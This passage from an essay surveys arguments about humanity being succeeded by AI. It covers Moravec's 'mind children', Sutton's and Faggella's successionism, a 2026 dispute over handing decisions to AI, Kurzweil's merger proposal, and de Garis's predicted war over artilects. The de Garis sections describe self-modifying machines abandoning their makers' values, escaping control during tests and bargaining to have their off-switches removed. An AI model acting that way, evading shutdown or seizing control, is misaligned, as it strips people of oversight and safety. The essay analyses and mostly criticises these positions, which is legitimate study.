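If the third position is right, people stay in charge. Penrose thought that if the first is right, people would have to face something like Moravec's future. He considered the remaining possibility dismal, because computers would outdo people and take over, leaving the planet ruled by "insentient robots".

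AI's recent successes in mathematics are strong evidence against Penrose's forecast that computers would always need human insight to guide them, but they are consistent with Searle's position, which allows a machine to have any ability. Progress since 1990 has therefore made Penrose's dismal case more likely relative to the case he believed in.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested how a civilisation that began with conscious minds might lose them. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) imagines uploaded minds that hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules because the modules do it better. Competition favours the minds that hand over most, and eventually nothing conscious may be left. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described such a society, rich and technically brilliant with nobody there to benefit, as "a Disneyland without children". The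 same pressure would act on Moravec's Exes, since they constantly redesign themselves and the less efficient ones get eaten.

Minsky had "no patience" with arguments that machines must lack some vital ingredient such as sentience or a soul. He wrote that philosophers who made them assumed from the start a magical spark with no detectable properties. He thought that human thinking is flexible because the brain can represent a problem in many ways and switch when one fails, and that people who saw a machine do this would think it conscious. Moravec similarly told Platt that if a robot says it is conscious and seems conscious, nobody can prove otherwise.

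That may be right, but anyone who wants machines to replace people needs some assurance that the machines are conscious, and the lack of a disproof does not provide it. A robot's claim to be conscious is especially weak evidence if, as Moravec proposed, its makers program it to say so. If consciousness had no detectable properties, nobody could tell, before or after the handover, a flourishing civilisation from one without any consciousness.

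Enthusiasts can accept this uncertainty if they expect enough from the machines. Someone who gives the machines a one per cent chance of being conscious, and thinks a conscious machine civilisation would be worth a thousand human ones, would expect replacement to produce ten times as much value on average. But the same person should prefer to wait. If civilisation could last a billion years, spending a thousand years finding out whether machines feel anything would take only a millionth of that time, whereas an immediate handover carries a 99 per cent chance of losing everything.

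Moravec argued against waiting. He said that an ice age, an incurable disease, an unstable sun or a large meteor would sooner or later wipe out humanity if it did not change itself. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which puts the natural risk of extinction over a thousand years at roughly one in a thousand. Human-made dangers are greater, but they include the machines themselves.

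### Being remembered

Moravec's other comfort was that the machines would bring people back in simulation out of interest in their own origins. He thought they could reconstruct human society down to the atom by tracing events backward in time, and could do so many times with little effort. He concluded that we are almost certainly living in such a simulation already.

Penrose called the physics of reconstructing the past "a total misconception", because no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. For example, light that left a Roman street 1,900 years ago is now 1,900 light years away, and no machine can catch up with it to recover the information it carried. Historians with better computers could still produce something like a Roman, but they would have to make up most of the details.

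Even a perfect reconstruction would not answer the worry about heirs that feel nothing. If computation does not produce consciousness, the simulated people would not be conscious either, so this argument depends on Moravec's assumption that the robots themselves are conscious. The motive he gave, fascination, is also a weak guarantee, since biologists are fascinated by the first cells but feel no duty to provide for them.

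### Weizenbaum's charge

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936, said that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf* and accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". He explained why in an interview with the German media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, published in German in 2000 (Pörksen, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*). Weizenbaum granted that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but thought he shared with the Nazis a degraded picture of human beings and the dream of a perfect new man. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, which made mass murder easier, and Weizenbaum feared that calling people information-processing machines would likewise make their end seem bearable.

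The parallel is unfair in an important respect. "Vermin" marked out some people for others to kill, while Minsky's "meat machine", the phrase Weizenbaum most disliked, covers everybody, including Minsky. Moravec also wanted to pay the whole human race a pension. But Weizenbaum was right that the language makes a difference. Moravec was openly trying to persuade readers that their replacement is only a new generation growing up, and readers who accept this have less reason to resist being replaced.

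Weizenbaum refused to argue about whether such machines could be built, which he called a losing game. He thought it a mistake to rest human dignity on what computers cannot do, because people are then judged by comparison with machines. His point has held up, since anyone who based human worth in 2000 on tasks that machines could not perform has had to revise the list many times. It also counts against succession, because if greater intelligence gave machines a right to the Earth, it would also give clever people a right to the homes of less clever ones.

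### Consent

Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who did not want this change. Moravec first answered, "They'll get used to it!" He then said that nobody would impose the change, because it would come through the free market. People would choose whether to buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that seems to be conscious and has their interests at heart.

People who buy cleaning robots agree only to have their houses cleaned. Nobody agrees to the last step in this sequence, when companies that have escaped human law in space return to take over the Earth, and neighbours who never bought a robot lose the planet too. Moravec expected the takeover to be swift, and people cannot agree to something that is over before they understand it.

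Moravec described a kind of bargaining for people who leave Earth late. They might arrange good terms for being absorbed by an established Ex, "like graduating seniors meeting company recruiters", or like Faust taking bids for his soul. But graduates can turn a recruiter down and go home, while Moravec's latecomers are negotiating with beings that would otherwise eat them. In this case, our heirs might share our values and still displace unwilling people. Shared values make this worse, if anything, because the heirs would understand what they were doing.

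Minsky avoided the question of consent by arguing that it made little sense to think of "us" and "them", since he expected people to replace their own organs and eventually their brains. This argument covers only people who want such replacements, and in his informal polls at least three quarters of his audiences thought human lives were already long enough. Minsky found this worrying and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. He asked who should decide what mind-children would be like, but offered no answer.

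### The view today

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, is probably the most eminent current advocate of succession. He argued to Patel that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will go on to superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable, and he encouraged people to feel proud of it. He said that whether to regard the machines as our offspring is "our choice".

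Sutton accepted that some successions would be worse than others, and told Patel that change should be voluntary. But if nobody can stop succession, people who object to it cannot refuse, and the first step of his argument rules out any institution that could consult them. He pointed out that most people already have little influence over the world, and thought its present state "pretty bad". That is a reason to give people more say, but it does not show that they would lose nothing by having none. Patel answered that people living under the tsar had good reason to want change, but also to ask what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good, but without feeling entitled to it because they were here first.

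Sutton also differs from Moravec on how the machines should be treated. Moravec had "few qualms" about keeping superior machines in bondage without a vote, because their makers could build them to enjoy it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of a 2023 event in Toronto, Sutton said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Sutton's position is more consistent, because if machines matter enough for their flourishing to make up for human extinction, their servitude ought to matter too. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a lecture in Los Angeles, called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and said people should meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

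The best-known quarrel took place in 2015, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for favouring human beings over digital minds. The word compares a preference for one's own species to racism. The charge is fair against someone who would dismiss a conscious machine's suffering because it is made of silicon, but not against someone who wants humanity to survive, since a person can object to being evicted without feeling contempt for the new tenant. Musk has since sounded more like Page. In October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus and many others took this to mean that Musk was ready to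 replace people.

Dan Faggella, who writes about the duty to build a "worthy successor", goes further than Sutton. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises his view that humanity is morally obliged to create a superior species and then step aside. Moravec had used the words "worthy successor" in 1993 as one of two ways to describe the outcome, and de Garis's Cosmists would build artilects even at the risk of human extinction. Because a duty of this kind overrides consent, the case for it rests entirely on the machines' worth, which is what we know least about.

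Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that thinking about AI risk is painful, so people will be drawn to any ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain some recent converts, but it fits Moravec badly. He was cheerful about replacement long before most people worried about AI, and joked to Platt that his endorphin levels might have been set wrong in infancy. A comforting belief can also be true, and the belief that nothing could replace us is comforting too.

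### Handing over decisions

A milder proposal, under which people would survive but a superintelligent AI would govern them, became a public controversy in November 2026. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quoted an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support such a handover, according to Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Both Teslo and Williams are critics of the idea.

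On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026, Axios) reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to the article, some people inside Anthropic thought advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro 2026, Newsweek) quoted him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

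*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams did not believe the denial, and argued that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's complaint that rival executives were speaking in slogans.

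Amodei's two principles could conflict, because a legitimate election might end self-determination by approving a handover that no later election could reverse. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that justified letting him choose. By that reasoning, voters could let an AI make decisions only if they could later take that power back. Keeping that ability would be difficult, since people could drift into the kind of dependence that Kaczynski described without ever voting for it.

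Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, thinks that arguments over "successionism" overlook a larger group. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, pointed out that many technologists reject replacement by AI but still expect the biological species to be replaced. They want its successors to be transformed versions of people, including themselves.

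## Merger: Kurzweil's expectation that people would become the superintelligences

Moravec thought of machines as humanity's children, but Kurzweil expected people, himself included, to gradually become the machines, so that a superintelligent civilisation would still be a human one. He called this change the Singularity and expected it around 2045, a date he based on a theory of how fast technology improves.

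### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil called his theory the law of accelerating returns. People build each generation of technology with the tools of the previous one, so better tools bring the next improvement sooner. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further. Each method eventually reaches its limit, but engineers then switch to another and growth continues. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Over that time engineers went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The computing power that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 every year.

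In the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil put the theory into equations. He assumed that the speed of computers, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, W, so that V = c₁W. He also assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, so that dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, and Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth.

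The exponential growth follows from the assumptions. If problems instead get harder once people have solved the easy ones, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to the square root of W, knowledge grows only with the square of time, so a period ten times as long brings a hundred times as much. For computing, the record supports exponential growth but not double-exponential growth. Kurzweil reported in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, which is between 13 and 14 doublings in some 18 years, or one every 16 months. Doubling every year would have multiplied the amount by more than 260,000.

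Kurzweil applied the law to technology as a whole. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The sum works if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

| Decade | Rate at its end (2000 = 1) | Years of progress | Total since 2000 |
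|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2010s | 4 | 40 | 60 |
| 2020s | 8 | 80 | 140 |
| 2030s | 16 | 160 | 300 |
| 2040s | 32 | 320 | 620 |
| 2090s | 1,024 | 10,240 | 20,460 |

The same method gives 20 years of progress for the twentieth century, which is also Kurzweil's figure. If the rate rises smoothly through each decade, the totals fall to about 14,800 years for the twenty-first century and 14 for the twentieth. Either way, the twenty-first century has about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024.

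Half of the 20,000 years fall in the 2090s, so the total depends heavily on the decade that people in 2005 could know least about. It's also unclear what a year of progress is. Kurzweil measured the pace partly by the gaps between milestones, using lists of major events that Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had gathered from 13 sources. People who compile such lists tend to remember recent events better than old ones, which makes history seem to speed up towards the present. Modis fitted the milestones to an S-shaped curve and concluded that change was already close to its fastest.

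### From implants to one civilisation

Kurzweil got from faster computers to merger in four steps:

1. Researchers scan the brain in detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells that travel through its capillaries, and work out how each region functions.
2. Billions of these "nanobots" stay in the brain. They exchange signals with neurons and with one another, and so add new connections to the hundred trillion that a person already has.
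3. The brain's capacity stays fixed while the artificial part doubles every year, so most of a person's thinking soon happens outside the neurons.
4. The superintelligences of the future are therefore people, and nobody faces a separate species that might turn hostile.

For the second step, he cited "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute, which could detect a nearby neuron firing, or make it fire, without touching it. Researchers there had used them to control the movements of a living leech. The work showed that electronics could exchange signals with nerve cells, but that is still far from adding to a human mind.

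The third step works quickly if its assumptions hold. Suppose that in 2030 the devices add one per cent to a person's mental capacity, and that the addition doubles every year. Within seven years it exceeds the brain's own capacity, and by 2045 it is about 330 times as large. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) likewise expected the nonbiological part to predominate in the 2030s.

In 2045 a person's neurons would do about 0.3 per cent of the thinking, so whether the mind was still human would depend almost entirely on the machine part that did the rest. Kurzweil called that part human because it would come from human civilisation and because engineers would base it partly on the brain's methods. The first reason is Moravec's argument from descent, which would also apply to machines that cared nothing for people. The second has weakened, because AI developers have mostly trained their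 systems on human writing and have not copied the brain.

### Whether the merged person is the same person

Merging with machines saves a person's life only if the result is still that person. Kurzweil held that a person is a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time, a view he called patternism. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he pointed out that the body constantly replaces its material. The proteins that power a synapse last about an hour, and half of the tiny tubes that give a neuron its structure are gone in ten minutes. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes in a stream as it flows past rocks. He overstated this when he claimed that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, since a neuron keeps most of its DNA for life. But people do survive the loss of most of their material, which is enough for his argument.

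Kurzweil then raised a difficulty for his own view. Suppose someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a perfect copy. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and sincerely says he is Ray Kurzweil. In the morning, someone tells the original that his old body and brain are no longer needed. Kurzweil wrote that he "may beg to differ". The copy has his pattern, yet Kurzweil is still lying there, so having the pattern cannot be enough to make the copy him.

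Gradual replacement seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace a few of Kurzweil's neurons with electronic equivalents, and neither he nor his friends notice a difference. The surgeons continue region by region until no biological neurons remain, and at no point does he seem to die. But Kurzweil noticed that the result is the same as if someone had copied him and then destroyed the original. If destroying the original kills him, gradual replacement apparently kills him too, and so does the ordinary turnover of his molecules. He left this puzzle unsolved and kept patternism as his personal philosophy.

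The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, and that this continuity can branch. Once the copy wakes up, two people have separate experiences, and killing either one ends a life. Gradual replacement never creates a second person, so it has no victim. On this view the two procedures differ morally even though they produce the same brain.

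There is some evidence that electronic neurons can work alongside living ones. Researchers in San Diego connected artificial neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of pattern as a fully living network. But the mixed circuit was tiny and held none of the memories or character that a person would want to keep.

Merger is harder to defend than replacement because it changes the pattern on purpose. The philosopher Susan Schneider objected in *Artificial You* (2019) that if a person is a pattern, a large enough enhancement may end that person. Kurzweil had addressed this problem through Molly, a character in his book who talks with her future self. The Molly of 2104 can change her appearance and personality in an instant, but says that her core changes only gradually. That is hard to reconcile with a law under which everything else changes ever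 faster. Kurzweil also quoted Vinge's doubt that a mind that had grown for thousands of years could feel any kinship with the person it began as.

Whether the merged mind is the same person matters little for everyone else's safety. A copy of a kind man is no more dangerous than the man himself, and a man who keeps his identity while his mind grows a millionfold may still lose his kindness. So even if patternism settles whether Kurzweil will live to see the Singularity, it leaves open whether other people should fear him.

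### Joy's objection and Hillis's reply

Joy feared that if people moved their minds into machines, "our humanity may well be lost". Kurzweil replied by defining human beings as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations, and succeeds. But by that definition, a mind that kept improving itself would count as human even if it had no affection, humour or fear of death, the qualities Joy was worried about losing.

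Hillis told Joy that people would get used to the changes. Joy found him quoted in Kurzweil's earlier book as saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Hillis was probably right that people would adjust. Deaf people who receive cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the nerve, do not usually feel less human. But people also get used to things that harm them, and a merger would alter the mind that later reports being content.

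Kurzweil offered a safeguard that Hillis did not mention. The nanobots could all leave the body on command, so anyone who regretted the change could reverse it. This would work well at first, but in the example above, a person who removed the nanobots in 2045 would lose more than 99 per cent of their mind, including almost everything they had learned with them.

### Keeping up with wholly artificial minds

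Kurzweil's safety argument requires merged people to be at least as capable as any AI that has not merged with anyone. Otherwise the unmerged AI is the superintelligence people have to worry about.

Kurzweil himself put neurons at about ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so the brain would limit how fast a merged mind could work. If a merged mind did 99 per cent of a task instantly but had to pass the remaining one per cent through the brain, perhaps to check that the person approved, it would still need a hundredth of the time an unaided person would take. It could therefore never be more than a hundred times as fast as that person. An AI without a brain to consult would not have this limit. The merged mind could catch up only by consulting the brain less, which would leave the human part with less control.

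Something similar has already happened in chess. For some years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner had little to add.

Kurzweil expected people to leave their biological brains eventually, so he did not think the brain would hold them back for long. He thought that uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, would be possible by the late 2030s, although gradual merger would be the main route. An upload would not have slow neurons, but it would begin as a copy of a brain that evolved for the needs of an animal, while engineers designing a mind from scratch could leave out whatever slows it down. An upload could redesign itself to compete, but Schneider's objection would then apply again.

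Kurzweil's schedule left people time to merge with machines before the Singularity. He expected advanced nanotechnology around 2025 and strong AI, meaning AI that matches and then exceeds human intelligence, around 2029. He also doubted that a machine with human-level ability would immediately start improving itself explosively. A hundred people from a shopping mall, he wrote, would not get far in improving human intelligence, even if they had the brain's design. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a million who thought faster would do much better still. He therefore allowed about fifteen years between the first human-level machines and the Singularity.

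*Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, by one of the book's reviewers, challenged Kurzweil's order of events. The reviewer thought that AI running on ordinary computers would arrive well before nanotechnology could scan every neuron. This has proved right. By the end of 2025, no one had nanobots in their brain, but AI matched specialists in many fields.

Kurzweil could have answered this objection, because he also wrote that strong AI could solve any remaining design problems in nanotechnology. People could then merge a little later, using devices that AI had designed. But they would have to trust an AI they had not yet merged with to design machines for the inside of their heads, and merger was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

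### People who decline and people who accept

Kurzweil accepted that some people would want to stay as they were. In 2001 he predicted that superhuman intelligences would seem to them like "transcendent servants" who met all their needs, and that this would take only a trivial part of the new minds' power. That would make the service easy to provide, but it does not explain why merged people would go on providing it. In his 2005 *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard warned that without regulation the gaps in intelligence between people would exceed those between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts.

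Kurzweil expected falling prices to close the gap between rich and poor. In 2005 he estimated that a new technology took about ten years to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good, and that in twenty years it would take two or three. If capacity doubles every year, a ten-year delay leaves the late buyer with about a thousandth of the early buyer's capacity, and a three-year delay with an eighth. Even an eighth is a large disadvantage when the early buyers are writing the rules. People who refuse the technology on principle never catch up, and de Garis expected them to reject Cyborgs as firmly as artilects.

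Moravec feared people who became unbounded robots, because no built-in law would bind them, so he wanted them to leave Earth as Exes. Kurzweil assumed that a superintelligence would be safe if it were one of us, but human motives include ambition, jealousy and revenge, which people did not choose and cannot easily remove. Ordinary people with these motives do limited damage, partly because they need other people's help and eventually die, but merger would remove both limits.

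### What Kurzweil conceded about strong AI

In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil proposed detailed defences against engineered germs and rogue nanobots, such as faster drug development and an artificial immune system. He offered nothing comparable for strong AI, writing that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area" because a greater intelligence would always get round measures devised by a lesser one. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled".

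Kurzweil instead wanted society to practise liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, so that the intelligence that grew out of it would share those values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he admitted. He thought an open free market was the best setting, because customers would have to accept each small improvement before the next one came. By "open" he meant competitive and free of secret government programmes, not that developers should publish their designs. He also expected AI to be inside people's bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

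In the question-and-answer essay, Kurzweil's imaginary interviewer asks what would protect people from a pathological AI. Kurzweil answers that only a more intelligent AI could, and the interviewer compares this to a world resting on an endless stack of turtles. In a journal article, Kurzweil (2006) wrote more bluntly that if a system is more intelligent than you and bent on your destruction, "there is really not much you can do about it". He admitted that good values were not a foolproof defence but called them the best available.

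Hibbard answered "it will be us" by asking "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to come first, and everyone else later if the powerful allowed it. He pointed out that "we" also build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody thinks an open market in them would reflect human values. Kurzweil did not trust openness for viruses either, and that same month he and Joy had argued in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

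Hibbard also disputed the claim that a greater intelligence will always get round its safeguards. He argued that it will do so only if it wants to, so designers should build machines that do not want to. Kurzweil's plan depends on such machines being possible too, since tolerant values protect people only if a superintelligence that could abandon those values chooses to keep them. Hibbard wanted engineers and regulators to ensure this directly, while Kurzweil left it to culture and the market. Customers can reject a product that visibly harms them, but they are poor judges of what a machine will do once it no longer needs them.

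### Brain–computer interfaces as a safety strategy

In 2024 Kurzweil still expected people to merge with AI by 2045. During the 2030s, he wrote, people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to computers in the cloud, so that AI would be an extension of people and not a competitor. He expected simple brain–computer interfaces to affect daily life within a decade much as smartphones do now. He also warned that if people failed to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question".

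The brain implants of 2026 are medical devices. Surgeons first put an implant from Elon Musk's Neuralink into a person in January 2024, and by early 2026 about twenty people had one, most of them paralysed and using it to control a computer. The implant has 1,024 electrodes. Its first user, Noland Arbaugh, could move a cursor at about 8 bits a second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Synchron's implant reaches the brain through a vein, as Kurzweil imagined, but has only 16 electrodes. Academic teams have turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at more than 60 words a minute. Patients have gained a lot from these implants, which restore lost abilities, but nobody yet uses one to think better than a healthy person.

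An implant with about a thousand electrodes has one for every hundred million neurons in the brain. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Reaching every neuron would take about 27 more doublings, or nearly 190 years at that pace. Useful merger might need far fewer connections, and progress could speed up, but it would have to be far faster to meet Kurzweil's date.

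Elon Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for people to achieve "symbiosis" with AI and avoid being left behind. He argues that people are already joined to their phones, but that typing with their thumbs is too slow. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, that merger was probably the best outcome. In January 2026 Merge Labs, a company he co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding, with OpenAI among the investors, to develop interfaces that work without electrodes in the brain.

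The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister disputed the case for a faster connection in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle, although their senses take in around a billion. If so, an implant would not speed up a healthy person much, and Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk might as well use a telephone. Bostrom had similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already deliver more data than the brain can make sense of, so the delay is in understanding the data. Kurzweil could answer that his nanobots would add thinking capacity as well as a connection, but no existing implant does this.

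Even a fast connection between a person and an AI would not make the AI share anyone's goals. It would let the person instruct the AI more quickly, but it would also give the AI, or anyone who broke into it, a way to influence the person. Kurzweil's character Molly raises the danger of losing control of the software in her head, and he agrees that this is a concern. He also wrote that once people had software running in their brains, governments would sometimes have "a legitimate need" to monitor it.

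## Species war: de Garis's predicted conflict over building artilects

Kurzweil hoped that merger would leave no separate species for people to fear. De Garis called this hope naive, because merger would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, and many people would refuse to change at all. He expected the dispute over which species should dominate to end in a war late this century that would kill billions.

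De Garis argued that nobody could ever be sure how an artilect would treat humanity, and that this uncertainty would divide people into camps willing to kill each other. One could accept the first claim and still expect people to settle the matter without a war.

### Why nobody could be sure of an artilect

De Garis made the argument about machines in his 1989 paper. He was worried about what he called a "Darwinian artilect", which changes its own structure, tries out the result and keeps what works, and not about clever machines that stayed obedient.

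1. Every machine has some top-level structures that judge everything else it does, and nothing above them judges those.
2. If the machine changes these structures, it has no standard left for deciding whether the change is an improvement.
3. Living things have the same problem, and survival settles it for them. Artilects might have no other standard either.
4. Any concern for people that the makers put in could change along with everything else.
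5. People would not be clever enough to foresee the effect of a change, so they would learn of it from what the artilect did next.

De Garis gave the example of a shortage of raw materials, in which artilects whose "moral circuits" had changed might save resources by removing humans, the inferior species that used the most. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people were unsuitable for machines that change themselves at random.

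By 2001 de Garis argued that engineers would have to evolve artilects, because the circuits would be too complicated for anyone to design. He made his own circuits by mutating them, testing them and keeping the best. This method depends only on how well each circuit scores, but it leaves the builder not knowing how the circuit works. Factory tests would not be enough, since a machine of human ability might escape control during the test. Some of his readers suggested putting a bomb or an off switch in every artilect. He replied that people could not switch off a whole network of them without ruining the economy, and that a single artilect could offer somebody a cure for cancer in return for removing the bomb.

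Part of this has come true. Developers train today's AI systems by calculated adjustments rather than random mutation, but they still get a system that nobody designed in detail. Zweibelson (2026) points out in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, that engineers can find the part that made a car's brakes fail, but if the car's AI makes a fatal decision, they cannot identify the piece of code responsible.

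The step about standards is weaker. A machine that plans its own changes could check before each one whether the new version would still pursue its current goals, and reject any change that failed this check. De Garis thought that artilects would not understand their own evolved circuits, so they might be unable to tell. Even if he was right, he had shown only that people cannot rule out the danger. The case for a war depends heavily on whether the risk is closer to one in two or one in a million, and his argument does not settle that.

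### The three camps

De Garis gave the Cosmists, who want artilects built, six arguments. Three are reasons to want artilects: human lives are short and small in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, building artilects could be a religion for people who believe in science, and artilects would be the next step in evolution. The other three are reasons to think nobody will stop the work: human curiosity, the money in the industry, and the rivalry between the American and Chinese armed forces. These last three would persuade an opponent that little time was left to stop the work, but would not persuade anybody that artilects are good.

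De Garis illustrated the Cosmist view with a visitor from space who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and Beethoven's Ninth would never have existed, and he thought that never building artilects would be a similar tragedy. But the rise of larger creatures did bacteria little harm. They still live almost everywhere, though animals eat many of them. The Cosmists would be risking the extinction of humans, who, unlike bacteria, can object.

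Cosmists would also say that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, put the figure at a trillion trillion trillion. He expected a hand-held artilect to outpace the brain by the first factor (10²⁴) and an asteroid-sized one by the second (10³⁶), so he seems to have measured worth by speed. By that measure, the Fugaku supercomputer would be worth about forty people, but hardly anyone would sacrifice one person to save it.

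The Terrans, who want artilects prevented, would say that killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people is self-defence, not murder, just like shooting a burglar to save a family. However, the burglar is already attacking, while the Cosmists are only building something that might attack later. A better Terran argument, which de Garis called Cosmist inconsideration, is that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. Moving the Cosmists to a distant planet would not remove the risk, because their artilects could come back.

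De Garis at first mostly left out the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves, to keep the scenario simple, but he gave them a larger part after readers wrote to him about them. He calculated that a grain of sugar has trillions of times more potential computing capacity than a brain. If a mother had such a grain put into her baby's brain, he wrote, she would in effect have killed the baby, since only about a trillionth of its thinking would still be human. Nobody could see the grain from outside, so the Terrans would not know whom to trust, and de Garis expected this to make them attack sooner.

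De Garis was a Cosmist himself, although he avoided taking a side for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite. He admitted choosing the names of the two sides to flatter his own. In his 2001 essay he wrote that the extinction of humanity would be a lesser tragedy than artilects never being born. But he also wanted to warn the public while it could still stop people like him, and he thought that a pure Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with his work. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and the idea of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. Asked whether he would go on if he knew his work would lead to billions of deaths, he answered both yes and no and left the question open.

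Zweibelson sorts today's factions into "boomers", who doubt that AI will ever escape human control, "doomers", who expect it to enslave or destroy humanity, and "groomers", who think careful management can turn an unstoppable technology into a blessing. These factions disagree about what AI will do, whereas de Garis's camps agree that artilects might kill everyone and disagree about whether building them is worth the risk. That would be a much more bitter dispute, because no evidence could settle it. Sutton and Faggella come closest to the Cosmist position, but most people who build AI say they can make it safe, not that human extinction would be acceptable.

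### How the war would start

De Garis described one route to war in his 2001 draft and called it speculation:

1. Household robots get cleverer with every model, and their owners begin to wonder where it will end.
2. Terran groups sabotage the companies that make them and assassinate their chiefs.
3. Something goes badly wrong. A robot might poison its owners, or robot soldiers might escape control.
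4. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry resist, but eventually all of them give in. Governments spy on suspected Cosmists at home.
5. The Cosmists set up a secret colony of a few hundred people in the asteroid belt, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They build artilects there, along with a weapon to protect themselves.
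6. The Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other, and one of them attacks.

His 2008 paper ends differently. The Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin a purge that they expect to kill millions, but the Cosmists have been reading the Terrans' arguments for years and are ready to fight back. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list summary of de Garis's interview with *Wired*, Finney (1997) contrasted him with Moravec. Both expected the machines' makers to leave for space, but Moravec thought this would bring a period of calm, while de Garis thought the Terrans would go after them.

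If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, all six would happen only about a quarter of the time. De Garis would answer that many other routes lead to the same war. He considered eight ways to avoid it, including one in which people get used to the artilects, which then ignore us and leave the planet. He thought this definitely plausible but ruled it out because he believed Terran leaders would never take the chance. He also found fault with the other seven. The eight did not include a ban that both sides kept because inspectors could verify compliance.

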